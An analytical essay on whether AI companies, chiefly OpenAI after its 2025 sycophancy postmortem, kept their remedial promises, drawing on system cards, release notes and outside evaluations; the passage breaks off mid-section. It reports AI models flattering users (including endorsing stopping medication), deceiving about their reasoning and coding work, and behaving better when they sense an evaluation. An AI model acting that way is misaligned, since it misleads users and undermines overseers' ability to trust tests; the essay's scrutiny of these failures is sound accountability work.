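# Whether AI companies kept the promises in their postmortems

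## What a postmortem promise is and how to tell whether it was kept

A postmortem is an organisation's written account of what went wrong, what caused it, and what the organisation will change. Software companies have long written them after outages, and AI companies now publish them after problems with their chatbots. OpenAI published one in May 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. The same month xAI, which Elon Musk founded, gave a shorter account of an unauthorised change to the instructions of its chatbot Grok. Anthropic has published similar accounts of drops in the quality of its model Claude. All of these accounts contain promises. They are hard to check because outsiders cannot see most of the promised work, and the obvious test, whether the failure came back, is a poor one.

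### The postmortem in software engineering

Google has described the practice in the most detail. Its *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of a 2016 book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), defines a postmortem as a record of an incident, its impact, the steps that resolved it, its root causes and the follow-up actions meant to prevent a repeat. The record should be blameless, because people who fear punishment keep quiet about problems. Its writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and they look for the weakness in the system that let a mistake do damage.

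Engineers call the follow-up actions "action items", which are commonly described as each having an owner and a due date. Google's guidance asks for an owner but not a due date. The version of *Postmortem Culture* in the company's later workbook also asks for a tracking number, a priority and a "verifiable end state", such as an alert that fires when more than a set share of machines disappears. Google's *Example Postmortem*, about an invented outage of a Shakespeare search engine, lists nine action items with owners but no deadlines, of which three are done and six are still to do. Instead of a date for each item, Google engineers Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017) suggest in *Postmortem Action Items* a general target for how long items may stay open, with someone following up on those that exceed it.

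Other companies do ask for a due date. *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, requires a priority, a responsible person and a due date for every action item. Atlassian's *Incident management for high-velocity teams* includes a template for recording who will take the actions "and by when".

These details matter because even companies that track their promises sometimes fail to follow through on them. After thousands of postmortems at Google, Lunney and colleagues named lack of follow-up as the most common shortcoming. Teams closed high-priority items faster on average, but among the items still open, those with the second-highest priority had been open almost as long as those with the lowest.

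The public AI postmortems mostly don't give an owner or a deadline for the changes they promise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) give neither for their process changes, and neither does the xAI statement that IT-Online quoted. The companies may well include both in internal versions. Leaving out the owners' names is easy to defend because customers don't need them. The missing deadlines matter more because a promise without one can stay unfinished for years and never be overdue.

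Companies can set public deadlines, which let anyone check whether they kept a promise on time. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic promised a technical postmortem "next week" in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, and it published one on 17 September. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, promised to publish a detailed repair plan "before the end of next week". It published the plan, *Code Orange* (2025), on 19 December, about a week late, and set a deadline of the end of the first quarter of 2026 for the repairs.

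### The vocabulary of AI failures

Simon Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's account, likened that account to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was a "personality bug". The difference matters for checking promises because an outage is easy to notice, while a change in a model's manner can look like ordinary variation. Much of the vocabulary in AI postmortems describes ways to detect such changes.

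Sycophancy, the fault described in OpenAI's account, is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. An evaluation is a repeatable test of a model's quality or behaviour. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says the purpose of evaluations is to reveal changes in behaviour before they affect users. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and others the old one, then compares the results. Alpha testing is an early trial of a version by volunteer users before general release. A problem is launch-blocking if it is serious enough to stop a model or update from being released. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's testing and risks.

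A company can also change how a model behaves without retraining it, by changing the system prompt or the harness. The system prompt is the standing instructions the company gives the model before the user's messages. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools.

A remedial commitment is a stated promise, made after a failure, to change a product or a process. Follow-through evidence is anything that shows whether the company made the change, such as a document, a code repository, an outside test or a staff member's account. A recurrence is a later failure of the same kind as the one that prompted the promise. Deciding whether two failures are of the same kind takes judgement because, as a coworker of Lunney et al. put it, incidents rarely repeat but sometimes "rhyme".

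### What the wording commits a company to

Political scientists have a similar problem with election pledges. *The fulfillment of parties' election pledges* (Thomson et al., 2016), a comparison of 12 countries, included commitments both to carry out policies and to achieve outcomes, as long as they were detailed enough to test. Postmortems contain both types. xAI promised an action, publishing Grok's system prompts, and a reader can look for the prompts. Anthropic said it would act to make similar issues "much less likely to happen again". To test whether it achieved that outcome, we would need to know how likely the issues were before, and Anthropic gave no figure.

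Promises also vary in firmness, sometimes within one list. OpenAI wrote "we commit to" blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, but it wrote "we plan on introducing" an alpha phase "in some cases." The commitment covers every launch, so OpenAI would break it by going ahead with even one launch despite such signals. A single alpha test would satisfy the plan, and if none took place, OpenAI could truthfully say that its plans had changed. A fair check judges each promise by the company's own wording and doesn't treat a plan as a commitment.

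A promise can be firm but too vague to check. Google criticises action items that begin with "Improve" or "Make better" because nobody can tell when they are finished. Lunney and colleagues show how to make an action item more specific by rewriting "Fix the issue that caused the outage" as an instruction to handle invalid postal codes in the address form safely. OpenAI's promise to improve its offline evaluations is weak by that standard. Anthropic's promise to run a broad set of evaluations for every system prompt change to Claude Code, its programming tool, is much better because one unevaluated change would break it, although outsiders may not be able to find out if that happened.

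### Why a recurrence settles so little

Whether the company made the change and whether the failure came back are separate facts, and all four combinations occur.

| | The failure came back | The failure did not come back |
|---|---|---|
| **The company made the change** | The change was too narrow, or it limited the damage without preventing the failure | The change worked, or nothing has yet put it to the test |
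| **The company did not make the change, or has not finished** | The missing change may have let the failure through, or the cause lay elsewhere | The company has been lucky, or something else removed the cause |

An example from Google fits the top left cell. A bug in its maintenance software erased the disks of a whole class of machines around the world within minutes, and engineers spent several weeks adding checks. A similar incident happened three years later, but the completed action items had "dramatically reduced the blast radius", so the engineers had done the work and it had helped, even though the failure returned.

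Cloudflare's experience belongs in the bottom left. After an outage on 18 November 2025, the company told hundreds of customers how it would stop a single update from causing widespread damage. On 5 December, a settings change spread across its network within seconds and, for about 25 minutes, disrupted customers who account for about 28 percent of its web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) wrote that day that the planned changes would have helped, but "we have not finished deploying them yet". Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) argues that fixing a known risk can take substantial engineering and that the rollout can itself trigger an outage, so incidents will often happen while the repair is under way. This is a persuasive reason not to call the promise broken, because less than three weeks had passed. It would be much less persuasive after a year, and a published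 deadline helps readers judge when a delay has gone on too long.

The right-hand column is easier to misread because nobody investigates an outage that didn't happen. In Google's Shakespeare example, the service collapsed when the discovery of a new sonnet sent traffic up 88-fold and users searched for a word found in none of the known works. One open action item was to let the service shed excess load. Another such surge might not come for years, so the absence of a repeat outage wouldn't show that anyone had done the work.

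Suppose a failure occurs at random, once a year on average. If the company changes nothing, the probability of six months without a failure is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent. If it keeps its promise and halves the rate, the probability of at least one recurrence in the following year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. For rare failures, then, six months without one is weak evidence that a company kept its promise, and one recurrence is weak evidence that it didn't. Recurrence bears more directly on a promise of a result, but even there one event is only weak evidence against a claim that failures would be "much less likely", while a cluster of them would be strong evidence.

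### Which evidence to trust

The best evidence that a company kept a promise is something anyone can inspect, such as a public code repository, a dated release note, or a new setting in the product. If a company says it will publish its system prompts, a reader can open the repository and check the dates, but cannot see whether the live product uses the published file.

Repeated outside tests come next. A researcher can measure a chatbot's behaviour directly by asking it the same questions before and after a promised change. One round is not enough, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next and companies keep updating their models. Tests can also miss the conditions that triggered the original failure. One of the bugs in Anthropic's April 2026 account affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and the company's own reviews and automated tests missed it.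 An outside tester who opened a new session each time would also have missed it. Even a good result does not show whether the company adopted the internal procedure it had promised.

Court and regulator documents can reveal that internal procedure, since courts and many regulators can compel a company to hand over records. These documents tend to arrive late and to cover only the matter in dispute. An official document can also prove less than it seems to. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asks xAI what tests it completes before it updates Grok, and whether it followed a different process for an update that May. The letter shows that officials wanted this information, but it doesn't establish what xAI did.

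Staff accounts rank fourth. An employee may have seen a review process work or seen colleagues skip it, but usually only within one team and for a limited time. People who speak about an employer also often have a grievance or a stake in the company.

The company's own word ranks last because the company gains from a good report. For internal changes, though, it is often the only evidence, and some company reports deserve more trust than others. In spring 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had completed its repair plan. The announcement names the new system that releases settings changes gradually and gives 7 April as the date of an emergency drill with more than 200 staff. Specific details like these are easier for a customer or former employee to contradict. They can also be evidence against the company. The drill was part of the programme and took place a week after the end-of-March deadline.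 Cloudflare had also promised in the plan to release changes gradually for "all production systems", but it opens the announcement by claiming only that changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases".

This order is a default, and some promises call for a different one. For a promise about what happens in a private meeting before a launch, the account of one employee who knows what happened there can be better evidence than any number of outside tests.

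### Five verdicts

Many promises can't be accurately described as simply kept or broken. Researchers on election pledges allow for partial fulfilment. *Trust and citizens' evaluations of promise keeping* (Thomson and Brandenburg, 2018) reports that parties generally fulfil well above half of their pledges at least in part. Postmortem promises need a further category because many of them have no end point. Unlike a promise to pass a law, a promise to review every change requires the company to keep doing it.

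Fenwick is an invented company whose chatbot told parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine after an update. Its postmortem reads: "From 1 June we will run a dosing test before every update and publish the score on our website."

| Verdict | What the record would look like |
|---|---|
| Kept | Every update since 1 June has a score on the website, dated before the release |
| Kept in part or late | The first score appears in September, or only the major updates have one |
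| Kept and then lapsed | Every update has a score until January, and the next five have none |
| Not kept | Updates go out all year, the scores page stays empty, and Fenwick admits that it never built the test |
| Cannot be determined | Fenwick promised to run the test but not to publish the score, and no available evidence shows whether it did |

The last two verdicts need the most care to tell apart. "Not kept" requires positive evidence that the company failed to act. A search that turns up nothing doesn't meet that standard, but Fenwick's empty scores page does, because the company promised to put something there and anyone can see that it is missing.

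If the chatbot gave another wrong dose in November, none of these verdicts would change, because Fenwick promised to run a test and publish the score, not to end the errors. But Fenwick could have kept a promise in December and stopped keeping it by March, so each verdict holds only up to the date of the latest evidence.

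## OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad model behaviour

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, although some of its testers had said the model felt slightly off. It withdrew the update within days. In its postmortem of 2 May it promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch if a model behaved badly. OpenAI published results from a sycophancy test that August. It is much harder to find out whether the company would stop a launch, and it has since released several models that scored worse than their predecessors on behaviour tests.

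### How the update got through

The update changed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it on examples of good responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI explains that the choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

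The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but people also like to hear they are right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often scored a convincingly written sycophantic response above a more accurate one.

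A useful signal can do harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an honest response scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest response. If user ratings carry 40 percent of the weight, training favours the flattering response, which scores 0.72 overall against 0.64. The flattering response scores higher whenever user ratings carry more than about 29 percent of the weight.

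OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law collected shorter explanations that two staff members gave at the time. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, a cause that the postmortem doesn't mention.

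OpenAI had several ways to catch the problem before release. It ran offline evaluations, in which a model responds to a fixed set of messages. Expert testers talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users. A small A/B test came last. OpenAI also had tests for deception and for hallucination, the invention of false facts, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

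None of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval and it judges A/B tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

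A few testers' impressions conflicted with these results. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it described in its postmortem as "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users reported that ChatGPT had praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick" and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

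### What OpenAI committed itself to

Besides making promises about alpha testing and release notes, OpenAI wrote in the postmortem that it was "integrating sycophancy evaluations" into its deployment process. It also said its safety review would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on indirect measures or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

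The blocking rule directly addresses the April decision. If the rule had applied then, the testers' unease could have outweighed the A/B test results. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reported that problems such as hallucination or excessive agreeableness would now be enough to stop an update.

OpenAI can't block launches over every hallucination, because every chatbot hallucinates sometimes and nothing would ever launch. But the postmortem gives no threshold for how bad a problem must be, and it doesn't name who would decide, so outsiders can't tell which signals OpenAI would consider bad enough to block a launch.

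### The sycophancy test

On 30 July 2025 Georgetown Law wrote that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had made the changes it promised. Eight days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) partly answered that question with results from an offline test of sycophancy. OpenAI gave each model a fixed set of realistic messages that could draw out a sycophantic reply, then scored the responses, with lower scores being better. The most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040.

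OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. It was 69 percent less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. Checking for sycophancy in A/B tests was a real change from April, when the tests had mostly shown whether people liked the model.

The system card is good evidence that OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy before releasing it, but weaker evidence of how sycophantic the model is. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in GPT-5's training. If it used the same method to produce the published scores, the model had in effect been trained to do well on the test. The figures from real conversations are more persuasive, though OpenAI calls them preliminary.

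The card also has no score for the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April. That score would have shown whether the new test can detect the failure that prompted it. OpenAI could have run the test on the withdrawn version, just as it ran other new tests on an older model later that year.

Withdrawing the update didn't rid ChatGPT of sycophancy. Users went back to an earlier GPT-4o, and the latest GPT-4o that August still scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as the model that replaced it. OpenAI had intended to retire GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5, but kept it available until 13 February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) described it as still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, and noted that it was at the centre of lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

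OpenAI did not break the blocking rule by keeping GPT-4o, because the rule covers only launches. This leaves a large gap, since OpenAI could block a new model for being as sycophantic as GPT-4o while still offering GPT-4o.

### Tests of deception, hallucination and emotional reliance

The blocking rule covers more than flattery, so OpenAI's tests of other behaviour also matter. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. One of its tests removes the image from a question about an image and checks whether the model answers anyway. OpenAI o3, an older reasoning model, did so 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5's reasoning model.

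The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports a rate of about 34 percent for GPT-5.1's reasoning model and 54 percent for GPT-5.2's, which rose to 89 percent when the prompt demanded a strict format such as a single whole number. These figures may not be exactly comparable with those for GPT-5, because OpenAI had since split the test by format. OpenAI says the rate was high under strict formats because GPT-5.2 put following instructions ahead of declining to answer. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.2's deception rate was 25.6 percent, up from 17.6 percent for GPT-5.1. OpenAI considers part of this increase arguably benign, because the model often tried to build the missing software from scratch and didn't pretend to have succeeded. In real ChatGPT traffic, deception fell from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1 to 1.6 percent for GPT-5.2.

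OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the final response, and used software to label any deception. The company repeated the test for GPT-5.5, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some kinds of deception were more common than with GPT-5.4 and others less common. Invented facts appeared to increase, although OpenAI suspects that removing the identifying details caused false alarms.

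OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports much better results. Astra misreported its coding work a quarter as often as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was a tenth as likely to fail to admit that its search tool was unavailable.

Models may behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 14 percent of samples, GPT-5 showed awareness that its alignment was being evaluated. Apollo, a lab that tests models for deception, could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than it would elsewhere. Apollo found even more talk of being tested in Astra's reasoning. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment.

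Hallucination rates have mostly fallen. GPT-5's fast model made false claims at a rate 26 percent lower than GPT-4o's, as judged by another model with web access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions released in ChatGPT that August, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on prompts from three deliberately difficult sets, one of them made up of medical, legal and financial questions.

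After the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI added tests of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. Its October *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable responses in 50.7 percent of test cases and the updated version in 97.6 percent. On a new test of conversations with users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the two versions scored 27.3 and 92.6 percent. The low August scores exaggerate the problem because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The tests didn't exist when the August version was released, so they could not have blocked its launch.

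OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that both tests had become part of its safety review before deployment. In March 2026, its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced harder versions in which a simulated user keeps talking and reacts to what the model writes. These versions are more likely to catch failures that emerge only in a long exchange. OpenAI used the same method in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and for Astra.

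This table lists the tests in the safety and alignment chapters of ten cards.

| Model | Sycophancy | Deception | Hallucination | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 update (October 2025) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | No | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) | No | No | No | Yes |
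| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT (August 2026) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the GPT-5 card has a sycophancy score. OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the results, since it promised only to make sycophancy evaluations part of its process. The newer mental-health tests also detect some sycophancy, since a model that encourages a delusion is dangerously sycophantic. They would not detect a model that praises a bad business plan, which is what many people noticed in April 2025.

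### Launches that followed worse results

OpenAI publishes these cards for models it releases. If it had blocked a model, the public would probably never have seen a card for it, so good scores can't show whether bad ones would have stopped a launch. The more revealing cases are models that OpenAI released even though they did worse than their predecessors on a test.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest of these cases. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9 percent of its responses broke OpenAI's policies, three times the 3.3 percent for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes the difference as statistically significant. However, it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online tests with real users. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

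OpenAI had already done much the same with GPT-5.3 Instant in March. The model's score on the standard self-harm test fell from 92.3 to 89.5 percent, but online tests showed no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI promised to investigate the disparity. With GPT-5.5 Instant in May, OpenAI judged that a decline in emotional reliance scores was not statistically significant and again cited reassuring online results.

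GPT-5.1 Instant scored worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, at 94.5 percent compared with 98.6 percent. Early online measurements also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI launched the model while it investigated further.

These launches resemble the one in April 2025, when OpenAI also had a warning from one kind of check but gave more weight to reassuring results from real users. But the later online tests counted harmful responses, whereas the April test had mainly measured whether users liked the model. The offline tests use conversations chosen to be difficult, so their scores don't represent ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score was also well above GPT-5.5 Instant's 85.2 percent in May. If OpenAI blocked every model that scored below its predecessor on any test, it would hold back many that were better overall, probably including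 GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a far lower rate of factual errors.

I would still be wary of letting the online tests make the final decision on a launch, because they are bad at detecting rare problems. Suppose a harmful response normally appears in one conversation in 10,000 and an A/B test covers 50,000 conversations. OpenAI would expect five harmful responses and might treat ten or more as a warning, since chance alone would produce that many only about 3 percent of the time. If the new model doubled the true rate, the test would miss the change 46 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that its online measurements of these problems have wide error bars, because bad responses are rare and the A/B tests are relatively small.

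GPT-5.1's reasoning model is harder to defend. Its deception rate in real traffic was 7.7 percent, while GPT-5.2's was 1.6 percent. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's rate as only slightly lower than GPT-5's, so deception became several times more common between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The postmortem lists deception as a possible reason to block a launch, yet the GPT-5.1 card has no deception test. The published figures don't show whether OpenAI learned of the increase only after the launch, in which case its checks missed it, or knew beforehand and released the model anyway.

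### Whether a bad result can stop a launch

Outsiders can't work out a passing score from the cards, partly because the tests keep changing. The same August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7 percent on emotional reliance in the October card and 68.8 percent in the November one. Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 card has "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain beyond the category names.

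OpenAI sometimes describes how it uses test results, and the GPT-5.4 system card comes closest to stating a rule for deception. OpenAI wrote that it used its tests on representative conversations mainly to look for worrying declines. It said that if it had seen a more substantial decline in the most safety-relevant categories, it would have investigated further and been more cautious in its assessment. That is a sensible use of an experimental test, but it is not a commitment to stop a launch.

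OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card mentions "safety launch requirements" in a passage about images related to self-harm, so the company had some conditions for release. Staff examined the model's failures by hand, blamed some on faulty automated grading, and concluded that the model met the requirements. They may well have been right. But OpenAI's 2025 promise was that human judgement could stop a model even if it passed the tests, and in this case staff used their judgement to clear a model that had failed some.

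The Astra card has the best evidence that OpenAI now lets behaviour tests block the use of a model. OpenAI introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. It also paused internal work that didn't comply with its new safeguards. It took these steps after earlier OpenAI models seriously misbehaved in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after it realised that Astra might be exceptionally capable at hacking. OpenAI doesn't state what score a model needs or whether a failure would also stop a public release. It introduced the evaluations more than a year after the sycophancy postmortem and in response to a different failure, so they provide little evidence about whether it would hold back a flattering chatbot.

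We would learn much more from records of a launch decision than from another set of scores. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked who had approved the April update and what results it had needed for deployment. The same questions apply to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6. Georgetown Law also cites a *Financial Times* report, published two weeks before the April update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. Such cuts are especially likely to weaken a rule that depends on testers' impressions, because testers need time with a model to notice that something is off.

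### Verdicts

**OpenAI kept its promise to evaluate models for sycophancy, based on evidence up to August 2025.** It tested GPT-5 for sycophancy, both offline and with real users, and published the results at launch. The lack of later scores doesn't show that OpenAI stopped testing, because it could be running the test without publishing the results. It also kept its vaguer promise to improve its offline evaluations, since it added tests in October 2025 and March 2026.

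**As of September 2026, we cannot determine whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches over bad model behaviour.** The strongest argument that it has not is the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which went ahead after reassuring online tests despite a significantly worse test result. But OpenAI never promised to block a model over every decline, and without a threshold nobody outside the company can tell whether this one should have stopped the launch. A documented case of OpenAI holding back a model over its behaviour would be strong evidence that the blocking rule works. An internal record of managers overruling staff who recommended a block, because the A/B tests looked good, would show that OpenAI had broken the rule.

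## OpenAI's promises of opt-in alpha testing and announced model changes

In its postmortem on the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI also said that it planned to let volunteers try some updates before release and that it would announce changes to ChatGPT's models, however small. These promises should be easier to check than the promise to block bad launches, because OpenAI can't recruit volunteers or announce a change without outsiders hearing of it. OpenAI has announced many small changes since then, but it disclosed some others only after users complained or after it had reversed them. There is no public sign that it has run an opt-in alpha test of a new chat model.

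### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI wrote that "in some cases" it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase to its testing, so that interested users could give it direct feedback before a launch.

OpenAI's promise of opt-in alpha testing is almost impossible to break because it has no date. Even after twenty launches without an alpha phase, OpenAI could say that the first alpha phase was still to come. If OpenAI had promised to let volunteers test every new default model for a week before launch, a single launch without that week would have broken the promise.

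The promise about announcements is much firmer. OpenAI said it would "proactively communicate about the updates we're making to the models in ChatGPT", whether those updates were "'subtle' or not". It also said its announcements of incremental updates would "now include an explanation of known limitations". Further down, OpenAI said only that it would "try to communicate even subtle changes" that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. It is fairer to hold OpenAI to the firmer version, because that version appears in its list of planned improvements.

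### The search for an alpha phase

People in an opt-in alpha know they are trying something new, unlike users in an A/B test, so they can look for problems and describe them. A volunteer in April 2025 could have reported that the model had started praising everything. But volunteers aren't typical users, and some might have enjoyed the praise.

OpenAI keeps two public logs of changes, the *Model Release Notes* and the *ChatGPT release notes*. The first, from May 2025 to August 2026, announces no alpha phase that ordinary users could join to try a new chat model. Neither does the second, from May 2025 to February 2026 and for late September and October 2026. Posts on OpenAI's forum don't mention one either, though they are weaker evidence. In *A program where users can earn temporary ChatGPT Plus access*, a user proposed giving that access in return for testing features, but was unsure whether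 something similar already existed. In *Early ChatGPT user using AI in real small businesses*, another user volunteered to test new tools but didn't name any programme to join.

Several schemes resemble the promised opt-in alpha testing but don't fulfil the promise. OpenAI limited its 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners and organisations. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invites applications from safety researchers, not ordinary users, and it predates the postmortem. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it gave business and university customers a temporary early-access switch, but individual subscribers were already receiving the finished model. Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu Feature Tester* describes a group run by the university, whose volunteers test features rather than models.

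The closest match is Health, a section of ChatGPT for medical and wellness questions. In January 2026 OpenAI opened a waitlist and gave a small group of early users access before the general release, so that it could learn from them and refine the product. These users had volunteered, but they were testing a feature, and the postmortem was about model updates. On a generous reading, it could still count, because OpenAI never specified what an alpha phase would test.

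OpenAI's earlier alphas were easy to notice. ForkLog (2024) reported that OpenAI had chosen a small group of subscribers to try a new voice mode and would notify them by email and in the app. TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT Alpha* describes a "Join alpha" banner that let users try ChatGPT's interface in other languages. When some unreleased "alpha models" appeared in ChatGPT's model list, apparently by accident, TestingCatalog spotted them before OpenAI took them down. A public alpha of a new chat model would probably have attracted similar attention, but a small one with private invitations might not have.

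OpenAI quotes unnamed "early testers" in its GPT-5.2 announcement. It had also quoted early testers of GPT-4o in March 2025, before it promised opt-in alpha testing, so the phrase isn't evidence of a new programme.

### Release notes before and after the promise

When OpenAI published the postmortem, Willison wrote that it looked as if users were "finally going to get release notes". OpenAI had been publishing them since at least July 2024, but some were nearly empty. In November 2024 it announced an update to GPT-4o mini by listing who would get it, without describing what had changed. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quoted, partly defended such notes, saying that staff often don't know exactly what training will produce and didn't want to give "false confidence with a shallow story".

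OpenAI announced even the sycophantic update, telling users on 25 April 2025 that it had made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". That may describe OpenAI's aim, but it did not warn users about flattery.

The number of entries in the model log has barely changed since the promise.

| | 18 July 2024 to 30 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 to 18 August 2026 |
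|---|---|---|
| All entries | 16 (1.7 a month) | 31 (2.0 a month) |
| Without retirements and updates to OpenAI's behaviour guidelines | 16 (1.7 a month) | 23 (1.5 a month) |
| Entries with a section on limitations | 0 | 2 |

These rates don't show what share of its changes OpenAI announced, because outsiders don't know how many it made. The model log also omits the launches of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI announced in its ChatGPT release notes, so users have to read both to find every announcement.

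OpenAI's descriptions of its model changes did improve. On 15 August 2025 it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, gave "Good question" as an example of the new style, and reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. A small change of this kind had gone wrong in April, but this time OpenAI told users what to expect. In March 2026 it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". It also announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

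OpenAI explained known limitations for only a few weeks. On 7 June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode might slightly reduce audio quality and that the voice still sometimes produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. It listed limitations for a new reasoning model on 10 June and for ChatGPT's search on 13 June. None of the 25 later entries in the model log has a section on limitations, although at least five cover small updates to chat models. In May 2026 OpenAI warned that an update to GPT-5.5 Instant would remove canvas, a workspace for writing and code, but it listed no weaknesses in the model's responses.

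OpenAI sometimes describes a model's limitations outside its release notes. In a comment on GPT-5.3 Instant, the Hacker News user sunaookami complained about the model's Japanese and pointed to a "Limitations" section at the end of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI left that section out of the release note, where users would look for it.

The earliest known failure to announce a change came about a month after the promise. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI said it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because its monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. Neither log has an entry for the deployment, so users who relied on them learned of the update only when OpenAI reversed it.

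### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and at least seven other models. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quoted OpenAI's release notes telling users that it would retire the older models when GPT-5 launched and switch existing conversations to the closest new equivalent. Users had no transition period, though that same day OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before retiring an old voice mode.

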